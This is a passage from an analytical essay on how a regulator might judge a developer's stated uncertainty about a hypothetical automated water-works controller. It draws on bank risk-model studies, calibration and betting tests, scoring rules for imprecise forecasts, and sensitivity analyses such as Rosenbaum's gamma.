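Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they have some evidence against it. Banks charged higher interest on loans under the new system, even when lending to the same firm in the same year. A bank that believed its optimistic estimate would have had a reason to charge less. The researchers could work out interest rates for only a small part of their sample, though, and banks may charge more for reasons unrelated to risk. Another innocent explanation is that supervisors had tied the banks to approved models that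 were hard to correct. But reported risk and actual losses diverged more where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves, so a lack of freedom is probably not the main cause.

A single developer could also end up submitting a flattering model without anyone intending it. Suppose five teams independently build a credal set for the water works, and each has a one in five chance of choosing a width that passes. The chance that at least one team does so is 67 per cent, and the firm will naturally submit that team's set. Every member of the team could truthfully swear that the set reflected their beliefs.

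People may also be sincerely overconfident. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) examined how midlevel Wall Street managers who packaged American mortgages into securities bought and sold their own homes. If the managers had expected a crash, they would have sold in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying. Instead they bought second homes and moved into more expensive houses. Their homes performed worse as investments than those of lawyers and of stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders. This suggests that the managers didn't keep selling the securities while expecting a crash, although the study cannot show what they thought about the riskiest mortgages, or whether they had protected themselves in some other way, such as by betting against housing shares.

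Incentives and sincere beliefs can reinforce each other. An engineer whose project depends on a small e may find the arguments for a small e more convincing, without feeling that they are lying.

A larger fine might deter a developer that knows it is understating its ignorance, but it will do little to deter one that is sure the plant is safe and so expects never to pay. An outside reviewer or a prescribed minimum width could correct either developer. Bank regulators have since set a similar minimum for the capital requirements that models produce. Colliard proposes distinguishing strategy from honest error by looking at how banks respond when incentives change. Tighter rules or a higher demand for loans should lead more banks to choose optimistic models if they are choosing strategically, but not if they are making honest mistakes. The German banks' errors do follow incentives, which suggests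 that they are not purely accidental. But wishful thinking follows incentives too, so this kind of test can't show that anyone lied.

### From understated risk to understated width

The bank studies show that firms understate risk, but not that they understate their ignorance. A default probability or a value-at-risk is one figure from one model. Basel II required banks to add a margin to their default estimates for likely errors, which is closer to a width. But Behn and colleagues compared only the reported estimates with actual defaults, so their results can't show whether the banks made that margin too small.

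A developer has much the same motive as the banks. At the water works, e makes up nearly all of the upper probability of harm, so a developer who shrinks e lowers a self-reported figure that the regulator penalizes for being high. Outcomes are also less likely to expose the developer's understatement. Behn and colleagues could compare the banks' estimates with tens of thousands of loans a year, and Begley and colleagues had quarterly counts of violations, each covering about 63 trading days. The water works produces only one result a year, which will almost always be that nothing happened.

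However, the size of the banks' understatement is a poor guide to how much a developer would understate. Cutting its upper probability by 29 per cent would change the verdict only if the honest figure lay between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 7,100. A developer with an honest figure of 1 in 1,000 would need a tenfold cut, which is harder to pass off as a difference of opinion. But raising the plausibility threshold from 0.15 to 0.82 would lower the figure by almost as much, and to an outsider it would look like a technical setting.

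The earnings forecasts that company managers give to investors provide some direct evidence about width. Most numerical forecasts are ranges, and managers have considerable freedom over how wide to make them. A narrow range affects the share price more. The finance magazine CFO reported on a study in which a forecast of a single number brought a return about half a per cent above normal. The study also suggested that managers use precision to appear in control.

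*Managerial Incentives and Management Forecast Precision* (Cheng, Luo and Yue, 2013) analysed 10,799 earnings forecasts from 1999 to 2006. When company insiders were about to sell shares, and so wanted a high price, managers gave good news in narrower ranges than at other times and bad news in wider ones. Before insiders bought shares, managers did the opposite. They seem to have chosen the width of the range to suit the insiders. However, an earnings range is not a credal set, because it covers a single number and mixes ignorance with the ordinary ups and downs of business.

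The managers were more restrained about narrowing their ranges than about widening them, probably because actual earnings come out soon afterwards and are more likely to fall outside a narrow range. The developer of the water-works controller gains from narrowing and faces no such announcement. The managers also adjusted the ranges less at companies with more institutional shareholders, who tend to monitor management closely, and more where investors found it hard to judge how precise the managers' information was. A regulator who cannot follow the world model would have the same difficulty as those investors.

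### When a wide set pays

Some banks have been far too cautious. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found only two violations in 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks, where accurate figures would have produced about 74. The banks had overstated their risk by 19 to 79 per cent. The researchers attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to a technical error in which the banks underestimated how far gains in one line of business would offset losses in another. The low count that Begley and colleagues found for 2002–2006 also suggests caution.

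So banks seem to have understated their risk mainly when capital was scarce. A bank with plenty of capital can report a cautious figure at modest expense and keep the supervisor away. At the water works, a cautious figure can lose the developer the whole contract. A developer whose honest width is above the break-even point is therefore in much the same position as a bank that is short of capital.

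Reputation may still deter a large developer from understating its ignorance. Suppose it runs 300 such works and would lose every contract after a single release. If it understated the width at one of them, it would gain B but risk losing 300B, and with q at 0.005 the expected loss of 1.5B would exceed the gain. If it used the same small e at all 300, it would gain 300B, but the chance of at least one release within five years could be as high as 78 per cent, assuming that releases at different works are independent. A total loss of about 1.3 times the value of the contracts would then be enough to deter it. However, this assumes that the true rate is as high as 1 in 1,000. At 1 in a million, the chance of a release anywhere is only about 0.15 per cent, so the developer could understate its ignorance at every works with little risk. A new firm with one contract and few assets has little to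 lose at either rate.

Other parties may gain from a set that is too wide. The company that now operates the works would benefit if the upper probability of harm for its replacement were vacuous. A reviewer whom the public would blame for a release, but not for a refusal, has a reason to doubt everything. Even the developer may sometimes want a wider set. If the regulator compares the controller with the present staff, the developer gains by exaggerating how little anyone knows about the staff's mistakes. After a release, it may want to argue in court that nobody could have known the risk. A company could also build artificial uncertainty into a deployed model as a pretext for turning away customers it doesn't want.

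## Can outcomes expose a width that is too narrow, or reward an honest one?

Once a system is running, a regulator can compare the developer's credal set with what happens, and a statistical test might show that the set was too narrow. A payment that depends on outcomes might give the developer a reason to report the set's width honestly. Both methods work well for frequent events, but the harms in a safety case are supposed to be rare.

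### Validity and calibration

A credal set is valid if it contains the true distribution. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, require this for every input that a model might receive, such as every state of the river. A tester can seldom check it directly, because each situation, such as a particular year at a water works, usually occurs once and produces one outcome, which doesn't reveal the probability behind it. The exceptions are datasets in which many people have labelled each item. Using such datasets, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, again found that higher coverage required larger sets.

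Testers therefore test a weaker property, calibration, instead. A single model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that harm occurs in 1 per cent of the cases to which it gives a 1 per cent chance of harm. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) defines a set of models as calibrated if some weighted average of its members is calibrated. If the weights may vary from one input to the next, every valid set is calibrated, so a set that isn't calibrated can't be valid.

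A perfectly calibrated model can still understate the risk in particular years. Suppose that floods occur in one year out of ten, and that the risk of a release is 1 in 1,000 in flood years and zero in all others. A model that gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 every year is perfectly calibrated, but it understates the risk in a flood year by a factor of ten.

To test a set, Mortier and colleagues first work out how large a calibration error chance alone would produce. They pick a random weighted average of the models, generate artificial outcomes from it and measure its error on them. They repeat this a hundred times, then search for the weighted average with the smallest error on the real data. If even that error is larger than 95 per cent of the artificial ones, they reject the set.

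They tried this on 1,000 artificial datasets of 100 cases each, where they knew whether the truth lay inside the set. The results depended on how they measured the error. With one measure, they rejected too many calibrated sets, and another often failed to detect that the truth lay outside the set. The measure that did best sorts predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency.

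Mortier and colleagues then tested neural networks on six real datasets, in ten combinations of dataset and network design. For ensembles of ten separately trained networks, they rejected one of the ten credal sets when they checked only the probability of the most likely label, and six when they checked the probability of every label.

They also built sets by dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units to get several different predictions from it. On everyday photographs, a small network with 10 per cent dropout labelled 77 per cent of images correctly and failed the easier test. The same design with 60 per cent dropout labelled only 30 per cent correctly but passed, which ought to worry a regulator. Mortier and colleagues suggest that heavier dropout may produce larger sets, which are more likely to include the truth.

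Their test applies the same weights to every input, although one model may be better in wet years and another in dry ones. Jürgens and colleagues let the weights vary, train a separate neural network to choose them, and keep fresh data for the test. In simulations with 400 test cases, the new test wrongly rejected calibrated sets about as often as intended, while the older test was usually too lenient. When there were two possible outcomes, the new test, with most of their error measures, always detected a truth just outside the set.

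The choice of error measure again strongly affected the results on real photographs. Jürgens and colleagues tested six sets of models on images of 100 kinds of object. They rejected calibration for all six with a measure based on squared differences, but for only two with a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one ensemble, the p-value (the probability of an error at least this large if the set were calibrated) was 0 with the first measure and 1 with the second. A developer who saw such results before choosing a measure could pick the one that gave the preferred verdict.

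### Betting against an upper probability

A safety verdict depends only on the upper probability of harm, and there is a simpler test for that. Like Walley, De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock (2023), in *Randomness and Imprecision*, treat an upper probability u as a selling price, and they let a sceptic who thinks that u is too low buy tickets that pay 1 if the harm occurs. In each round, the sceptic's capital is multiplied by

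1 + b(y − u)

where y is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and b sets the size of the bet. The sceptic may choose any b from 0 to 1/u, and the upper limit keeps the capital from falling below zero.

If the true probability of harm, p, is no higher than u, the expected value of this factor is 1 + b(p − u), which is at most 1, so the game never favours the sceptic. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) puts Ville's inequality at the centre of this kind of testing. When the bound is true, the inequality limits the sceptic's chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake to at most 1 in 20. A sceptic who gets there has grounds to reject the bound, with at most a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a true one.

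The word "ever" makes the betting test useful to a regulator, who can look at the record every year and stop at any time. An ordinary p-value doesn't allow this, because researchers who recalculate it after each observation and stop as soon as it falls below 5 per cent will typically reject a true hypothesis sooner or later. Ramdas and Wang show that a second auditor can also take over the accumulated evidence and continue with different bets. The rounds needn't be independent, provided u is a correct bound in each round given everything that has happened so far.

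Suppose the developer of the water-works controller claims an upper probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the sceptic suspects that the true probability is 1 in 1,000. If the sceptic is right, capital grows fastest in the long run when b is about 9. The sceptic then loses 0.09 per cent of the capital in each year without a release, and each release multiplies the capital by ten. Two releases within the first 1,790 years or so would raise the capital above 20 times the stake. If the sceptic instead set b at 1,000, a single release within the first 38 years would be enough. But the sceptic would then lose a tenth of the capital in each year without a release, and would have less than 1 per cent left after 44 such years.

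### Three thousand trials

A regulator that fixes the amount of data in advance can calculate how much it needs. Suppose it observes 3,000 independent trials, each a year at one works, and rejects the bound if there are two or more releases. If the true rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of releases is 0.3 and the chance of two or more is 3.7 per cent. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the expected number is 3 and the chance of two or more is 80 per cent. The regulator can't reject on a single release, because even at the limit the chance of at least one is about 26 per cent. The betting test with b at 9 needs more trials, about 4,100, to reach the same 80 per cent because it lets the regulator stop at any time.

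A single works would need 3,000 years to complete these trials. A developer that ran 300 similar works could complete them in ten, if the works are independent and equally risky, which is doubtful when they run identical software. If the bound is wrong by a factor of ten, there will be roughly three releases of unsafe water in those ten years, so the regulator will discover that the width was too narrow through the harm that the limit was meant to prevent.

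An early release would still be strong evidence against the claimed bound. Under that bound, a given works has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a release in its first five years, so a regulator who saw one could reasonably stop believing the developer. But even if the true rate is ten times the limit, only about 1 in 200 works will have a release that soon.

A simulator could produce 3,000 simulated years overnight, but releases would occur at whatever rate the modellers had built into it. These years can expose mistakes in the controller, but they can't show how often the simulator is wrong, which e is supposed to cover.

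Banks are much easier to test, because a value-at-risk is a claim about a loss that should be exceeded on one trading day in a hundred. In the Basel rules, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) sorts banks into three zones by their number of exceptions, or violations, over 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, where the multiplier used to set its required capital is 1.50. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00, one third higher than in the green zone.

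BIS concedes that either an accurate or an inaccurate model may put a bank in the amber zone. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, but BIS calculates that it will produce exactly five in 6.7 per cent of samples. It will produce five or more in about 11 per cent. The red zone is much less ambiguous, since an accurate model reaches it in about one in 4,000 samples. A bank whose losses exceed the value-at-risk ten times as often as it claims should expect about 25 exceptions and will almost certainly be in the red zone within a year.

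A regulator would need 25,000 years of operation to expect 2.5 releases under a bound of 1 in 10,000 a year. Banks that were short of capital underreported their risk despite annual tests and graduated penalties, and the developer would face no such test.

### Precursors and everyday quantities

The regulator could count the failures that lead to a release, rather than wait for a release. In the reference model, the dosing control fails with probability 1 in 1,000 a year. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the previous calculation needs only a tenth of the data, and 300 trials, each a year at one works, give an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the claim. A developer with 300 works could complete the trials in a year, possibly without any unsafe water reaching the public.

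But the risk of a release depends heavily on c, the probability that the alarm fails given that the dosing control has failed, and separate counts of dosing failures and alarm failures don't determine c.

To test c, the regulator needs occasions on which the dosing control has failed. Five could be enough to expose a claim that c is at most 0.05 when it is really 0.5. The chance of two or more alarm failures in five dosing failures is about 2 per cent if c is 0.05 and 81 per cent if c is 0.5. But if the dosing control fails at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, five failures would take about 5,000 years of operation.

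Staff could deliberately switch off the dosing control five times in a week and check whether the alarm sounds. This would be worth doing because it would reveal a broken alarm. However, the drills don't reproduce whatever would make the control fail in practice. If the main danger is a power cut that disables both the control and the alarm, the alarm will sound in every drill but not during the power cut.

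The regulator could also test the model on quantities that it can measure often. A works that records its chlorine level every hour produces 250 readings in less than eleven days. If the model gives an upper probability of 1 per cent that a reading falls below some level, a betting test could expose a serious error within weeks. A developer whose intervals for ordinary chlorine levels are too narrow deserves less trust about releases as well.

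Passing such a test is much weaker evidence. In the contamination model, the credal set includes distributions that agree with the reference model about almost every ordinary hour but differ from it in a flood. Thousands of normal readings can't distinguish between these distributions, so they can't show that e should be 0.00005 rather than 0.001. Anyone who estimates the probability of a release from ordinary readings must assume a connection between the two, and the width is partly meant to reflect doubts about that connection.

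### Passing a test without knowing anything

This kind of test can expose only a set that is too narrow. If the developer states an upper probability of 1, the sceptic's capital is multiplied by 1 + b(y − 1), which is never more than 1. More generally, raising the upper probability u lowers the sceptic's winnings in every round, so a developer that passes with one upper probability would also have passed with any higher one.

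De Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise*, ask whether any computable betting strategy could make a sceptic infinitely rich against a given interval of probabilities over infinitely many rounds. No sequence of outcomes allows this against the interval from 0 to 1. For any narrower fixed interval, the sequences on which every such strategy fails form a "meagre" set, a topological term for negligibly small. De Cooman and De Bock conclude that the essential distinction is between vacuous forecasts, which give the whole interval from 0 to 1, and all others, and that the distinction between precise and imprecise forecasts matters less. This is mildly encouraging for an auditor, because outcomes could refute even a wide interval if it is narrower than 0 to 1. But the result concerns infinite sequences, and an auditor has only finitely many outcomes.

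A developer seeking approval can't use the vacuous bound, because any upper probability above the harm limit means refusal. The limit therefore encourages the developer to report a low upper probability, while the test discourages it from reporting one that is too low. Ideally, the developer would report the lowest upper probability that it expected to survive testing, but when harms are this rare, the test does very little to discourage a figure that is too low.

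Some tests of precise forecasts are also easy to pass without any knowledge. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018) describe a game in which, before each forecast, a sceptic announces how much to bet at every probability the forecaster might state. If the bet changes continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can always keep the sceptic's capital from growing. When the sceptic would bet on the event at low probabilities and against it at high ones, the forecaster states a probability in between at which the bet is zero. When the sceptic would bet on the event at every probability, the forecaster states 1, and when the sceptic would always bet against it, the forecaster states 0.

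Such forecasts can be absurd. If the test checks only whether forecasts match outcomes on average, the forecaster can pass by calling the event certain whenever it has happened more often than forecast so far, and impossible whenever it has happened less often. Vovk and colleagues show that the running totals of forecasts and outcomes then never differ by more than 1, although every forecast is a blind guess. Stricter tests, which compare forecasts with outcomes separately at each level of probability, require a subtler method, but the forecaster can still pass them without knowing any more about the events.

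The economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result in 2003. If a test ends after a fixed number of rounds and rarely rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can pass it just as reliably by choosing forecasts partly at random, whatever the outcomes. In 2008, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to open-ended tests whose verdict at any time depends only on forecasts for situations that have arisen so far. They also showed that there are tests an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. Such tests must use what the forecaster would have predicted in situations that haven't arisen by the time of the rejection.

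These results matter less for a fixed safety bound than for hourly chlorine forecasts. The ignorant forecaster passes the test by moving the forecast to wherever the test is weakest. A developer that must state an upper probability below 1 in 10,000 every year cannot do this, but one that forecasts chlorine hourly can adjust its forecasts as the readings come in. For hourly forecasts, a regulator therefore has good reason to demand the whole world model in advance, including its predictions for floods and power cuts that may never happen, and to forbid undisclosed revisions.

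### Paying for an honest report

Instead of only testing forecasts after the event, we can pay forecasters in a way that makes honest reporting their best choice from the start. A scoring rule sets the payment based on the reported probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters expect to earn at least as much by reporting their true belief as by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if they expect to earn less from any other report.

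One example is the quadratic rule. If a forecaster reports a probability r for an event, the regulator pays

£1 million × (1 − (y − r)²)

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the probability is p expects to lose £1 million × (p − r)² by reporting r instead. The loss is zero only when r equals p, so the rule is strictly proper.

For rare harms, though, the penalty for a false report can be tiny. Suppose the developer believes that the probability of a release is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 10,000. Its expected loss under this rule is 81 pence a year. A logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is much more sensitive to small probabilities. With the same £1 million unit, the expected loss is about £1,400 a year.

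Neither sum would deter a developer for whom approval is worth £10 million. Over five years, the logarithmic rule would need a unit of about £1.4 billion to make honesty more profitable than dishonesty, and a single release would then cost a dishonest developer about £3.3 billion more than an honest one. That would be even harder to collect than the fine of about £2 billion needed to deter the same developer.

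The regulator also cannot score an honest report of 1 in 1,000, because the developer is refused approval, so its system never runs and produces no outcome. The regulator can pay a fixed sum for a report that leads to refusal, but the developer would weigh that sum against the value of approval. Calculations like the one above make the scoring rule look better than it is, because they assume that the regulator could score both reports.

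### Why the usual rules fail for credal sets

A forecaster whose honest belief is a credal set rather than a single probability faces a further difficulty, because each distribution in the set gives a different expected payment for the same report. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, call a scoring rule proper for credal sets if the honest report does at least as well as any other report under every distribution in the forecaster's set. They prove that a rule can satisfy this only if it pays the same whatever the forecaster reports, so no strictly proper rule exists.

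A forecaster who knows nothing has a vacuous set, which includes one distribution under which a release is certain and another under which it is impossible. To make this forecaster honest, the rule must pay at least as much for the vacuous report as for any other, whether or not there is a release. To make a forecaster who believes the probability is exactly 1 in 1,000 honest too, the rule must let them expect to earn at least as much by saying so as by pretending to know nothing. Since the vacuous report never earns less, and this forecaster thinks both outcomes are possible, the two reports must earn exactly the same in each outcome. The same argument applies to any other set containing a distribution that allows both outcomes. A regulator who pays forecasters enough to admit complete ignorance therefore can't pay them anything extra for knowledge.

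Singh and colleagues summarise earlier work that reached similar conclusions. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that a scoring rule for credal sets must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let a more precise forecast beat some imprecise ones whatever happens. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler pointed out in 2015 that these compromises can reward false precision. In 2017, Miriam Schoenfield showed that any continuous rule either is trivial or fails to encourage calibrated forecasts in natural situations. For a regulator, false precision is the worst of these failures, because the developer already has a reason to make its set too narrow.

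### A lottery over decision rules

Singh and colleagues get around this problem by having the decision-maker tell the forecaster beforehand which rule they will use to combine the members of the credal set. Anyone who has to act on a credal set needs such a rule, for example averaging the expected results or looking only at the worst. Once the forecaster knows the rule, they can use it to compare reports that were previously incomparable. The forecaster then receives a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision-maker gains or loses by acting on the report. Under this arrangement, honesty is always one of the forecaster's best options.

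Other reports can earn the same payment as the honest one. Suppose the regulator announces that it will look only at the worst case, and the developer's honest range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Reporting the single figure of 1 in 1,000 leads to the same decision and the same payment as reporting the whole range. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem affects every announced rule that respects unanimity, meaning that the rule ranks one action above another whenever that action has the higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. The problem is fairly harmless for a safety verdict, which uses only the upper probability. It matters if the regulator wants to know how much of a high figure comes from ignorance.

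To get the whole set, the decision-maker keeps the exact rule secret until the report is in. In the water-works case, the regulator would combine the two ends of the range as

w × upper probability + (1 − w) × lower probability

and act as if the result were the true probability of a release. It would announce beforehand only that it will draw w at random between 0 and 1. A forecaster who misstates either end will then cause the regulator to act on the wrong probability for almost every value of w, and will expect a smaller share as a result. Singh and colleagues prove that such a lottery makes the score strictly proper, provided that every possible weighting has a chance of being drawn and that the decision-maker has a unique best action for each probability.

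The second condition is hard to meet in licensing. A regulator that can only approve or refuse will take the same action at 1 in 20,000 as at 1 in a million, so its decisions don't reward the forecaster for distinguishing between them. The condition is easier to meet when the decision is a matter of degree, such as how much treated water to keep in reserve.

The lottery also conflicts with the purpose of an upper probability. With an honest range of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the weighted figure is below the harm limit whenever w is less than about 0.099. If the regulator acted on the draw, it would approve the controller about one time in ten, even though its upper probability is ten times the limit. The regulator could instead decide the licence on the upper probability and use the lottery only for payments. But it would then have to work out what it would have gained from decisions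 it never took, and if it refused the licence, it would never learn whether the controller would have caused a release.

The theorem assumes a forecaster who cares only about the score, but a developer also cares about the £10 million. If the regulator gives the developer a small share of the public's gains and losses, the value of approval will far outweigh the score. If the share is large enough to matter, one release will bankrupt the developer. The rarity of the harm makes this problem worse for credal sets, as it does for single probabilities, because an honest report and a false one will earn the same in nearly every observed year, apart from small differences in what the regulator spends on precautions.

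Scoring rules therefore seem better suited to outside forecasters who gain nothing from approval. A regulator could hire several and score their forecasts of hourly chlorine levels, dosing faults and sensor failures, where outcomes arrive soon enough for accuracy to affect their pay. The scores would help the regulator identify which forecasters are realistic about what they don't know about the daily running of the works. The regulator would still have to decide whether to trust the same forecasters about a flood that none of them has seen.

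## How does a safety verdict change as the width is varied?

When a harm is rare, a regulator cannot rely on outcomes or payments to show in time whether the developer chose the right width, but it may not need to know. If the controller passes at every width that anyone could reasonably propose, or fails at all of them, the disagreement about width does not affect the decision. An analyst can check this by repeating the calculation at many widths and seeing where the verdict changes. Nuclear engineers run sensitivity studies on a similar principle.

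### Sweeping the width

The analyst starts with a nested family of credal sets, in which each wider set contains all the narrower ones. Contamination provides such a family, because raising e adds distributions and removes none. The analyst then plots the upper probability of harm against the width. The curve can't fall as the width grows, because adding distributions can't lower the maximum. The break-even width is where the curve crosses a horizontal line marking the harm limit. The system may run if the evidence excludes every distribution outside the set at that width, or at least those that put the probability of harm above the limit.

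For contamination, the crossing point takes one line of algebra. The upper probability of harm, (1 − e) × p0 + e, can also be written as p0 + e × (1 − p0). Setting this equal to the limit and solving for e gives

break-even e = (limit − p0) / (1 − p0)

At the water works, the break-even width is 0.000099 / 0.999999, or about 0.000099, which is 1 in 10,100. The developer who chose 0.00005 is at about half that width, and the one who chose 0.001 is at about ten times it. They now need to agree only on whether e is above or below 1 in 10,100. If three reviewers propose 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.01, their widths differ by up to a factor of twenty, but they all refuse the controller because all three widths are above break-even.

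It is much harder to show that e is below the break-even width. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from its track record, a developer would need about 30,000 comparable models, none of which had turned out wrong.

The method comes from robust Bayesian analysis, which James Berger defines in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior, a distribution that describes someone's beliefs before they see the data, and Berger assumed that nobody can specify one exactly. The usual remedy is to vary the prior within some neighbourhood and see how far the answer moves. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, trace this idea to work by Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good in 1952. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated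 Priors*, varied the prior by contamination, where ε is the amount of error in the prior that someone considers possible.

Berger and Berliner also studied smaller families that admit only some contaminations, such as symmetric ones with a single peak. A regulator could similarly restrict the contaminations at the water works by accepting that the chance of a release is at most 1 in 10 even if the reference model is wrong. The break-even e would then rise to about 0.00099, ten times its previous value. The developer would have to justify the 1 in 10, but that may be easier than proving that the model is almost certainly right.

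The economist Charles Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. A narrow credal set is a strong assumption. Varying the width shows how strong an assumption the developer needs in order to pass, so that other people can judge whether they believe it.

### The same margin in odds

Besides contamination, a set can be widened by letting the odds of harm be wrong by up to a factor of k. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the reference model's odds of a release are p0 / (1 − p0). The credal set contains every distribution that gives a release between 1/k and k times these odds. Statisticians use a more general version, the density-ratio class, which *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes as bounding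 the ratio between the probabilities of any two events.

The highest odds in the set are k × p0 / (1 − p0). Setting them equal to the odds at the harm limit gives

break-even k = [limit / (1 − limit)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)]

At the water works this is about 100. The widths in each row of this table produce the same upper probability of harm:

| Upper probability of harm | Contamination weight e | Odds multiplier k | Verdict |
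|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 1 | May run |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 | 10 | May run |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.000049 | 50 | May run |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000099 | 100 | Exactly at the limit |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000999 | 1,001 | May not run |

A developer could truthfully write that the controller is safe unless the odds are wrong a hundredfold. An opponent could reply, also truthfully, that it is safe only if the reference model is 99.99 per cent sure to be right. Both statements describe the same controller with the same p0 and limit, though the first sounds comfortable and the second sounds almost impossible to establish. A more neutral statement is that the controller is safe as long as all the errors in the model together add no more than 99 in a million to the yearly risk.

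The two families represent different kinds of error. Multiplying the odds suits a model with the right mechanisms but uncertain failure rates, while contamination suits a model that might be wrong in a way nobody can describe. They also respond differently to engineering improvements. If the engineers cut p0 tenfold, the break-even k rises from 100 to about 1,000, but the break-even e rises by only about 1 per cent.

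So the developer has to justify the family as well as the width. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, lists Berger's requirements for a family of priors: it should be easy to specify and interpret, easy to compute with, big enough to reflect the uncertainty, and usable in problems with many dimensions. Pericchi also distinguishes a class of reasonable priors from a reasonable class of priors. This distinction matters if the developer objects that nobody believes the worst distribution in the contamination set, which makes a release certain if the model has any error. The objection is good if every distribution in the set must be believable by itself, but weak if the set is only a device for producing upper and lower probabilities. The regulator should say beforehand which kind of set it wants.

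Watson and Holmes give an example in which the choice of family affects whether a decision looks robust. In their fictitious example, a health service must decide whether to pay for a new vaccine or continue treating people who fall ill. Their model had 28 uncertain parameters and slightly favoured treatment. They first compared the two options' worst expected losses over all distributions within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model. Even at a very small radius, vaccination became the better choice, because the worst case concentrates on rare and expensive outcomes, and treatment had more of those. They then gave the simulated outcomes random weights and counted how often each option did better. Treatment still did better more often, even when the weights varied a great deal.

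They call the choice of radius an open problem. At the water works, the break-even radius is about 0.00036 if the divergence is measured in the direction they use, a figure that would mean little to most regulators. In a second example, on breast cancer screening, they made radii of about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3 easier to interpret by equating them with shifts of 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the probability towards worse outcomes.

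Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, replied that these neighbourhoods are too abstract for intuition to guide the choice of radius. They also warned that a fixed radius can give a false impression of robustness when there is a lot of data. For a bell-shaped distribution, a given radius allows only a tenth of the shift when there is a hundred times as much data. A developer could therefore flatten the curve by running its simulator for a million more years, although the simulator might be just as wrong as before.

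### A hidden cause of lung cancer

Medical statisticians have used an odds sweep on the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer. A 1964 study by E. Cuyler Hammond paired each of 36,975 men who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day with a similar nonsmoker. In 122 pairs exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker. If smoking were harmless, and each man in a pair had been equally likely to be the smoker, the deaths should have been split about evenly between smokers and nonsmokers. But the men had not been assigned to smoke at random, and in 1958 the statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that genes might make some people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer.

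Paul Rosenbaum's method lets a hidden cause change the odds of smoking within a pair by up to some factor, gamma. At a gamma of 5, the man who died could have had up to a five in six chance of being the smoker, even if smoking did nothing. At that chance, the smoker would be the one who died in about 102 of the 122 pairs. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) reports that the chance of a result at least as extreme as Hammond's is at most 3 per cent at a gamma of 5, but could be 10 per cent at a gamma of 6. With the usual cutoff of 5 per cent, the break-even gamma lies between 5 and 6.

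*Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) quotes Rosenbaum's interpretation that a hidden cause could explain the deaths only if it raised the odds of smoking sixfold and predicted lung cancer almost perfectly. This is more useful than the number alone because a geneticist can say whether any known gene comes close to that.

Once someone has named a possible cause, the worst case may be too harsh. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) points out that the usual method treats every man who died as having the hidden trait and every partner as lacking it. With a real gene, some pairs would contain two carriers, some would contain none, and in some the carrier would have survived. The developer of the water-works controller could make a similar argument about a power cut if it could show that the alarm's battery usually works.

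Gamma can also mislead in the other direction, because it limits the bias in every pair. One man who was certain to smoke would make the true gamma infinite, even if the bias in most pairs was small. The odds multiplier k has the same problem. Suppose the river floods one year in fifty, and the risk of a release is 1 in 1,000 in a flood year and 1 in a million in any other year. The average risk is about 1 in 48,000, which passes, but the odds in a flood year are a thousand times the reference model's. The developer therefore has to say whether k applies to the average risk over all years or to the risk in each kind of year.

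The E-value, introduced by Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding, makes this kind of analysis easier to report. (It has nothing to do with the e-values used in betting tests.) It is the weakest association that a hidden cause would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio, R. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

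In Hammond's pairs, 110 deaths against 12 give a ratio of about 9.2 and an E-value of about 18. This E-value applies to the estimated ratio and makes no allowance for chance, which is one reason *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends also reporting an E-value for the confidence interval.

### Two choices at once

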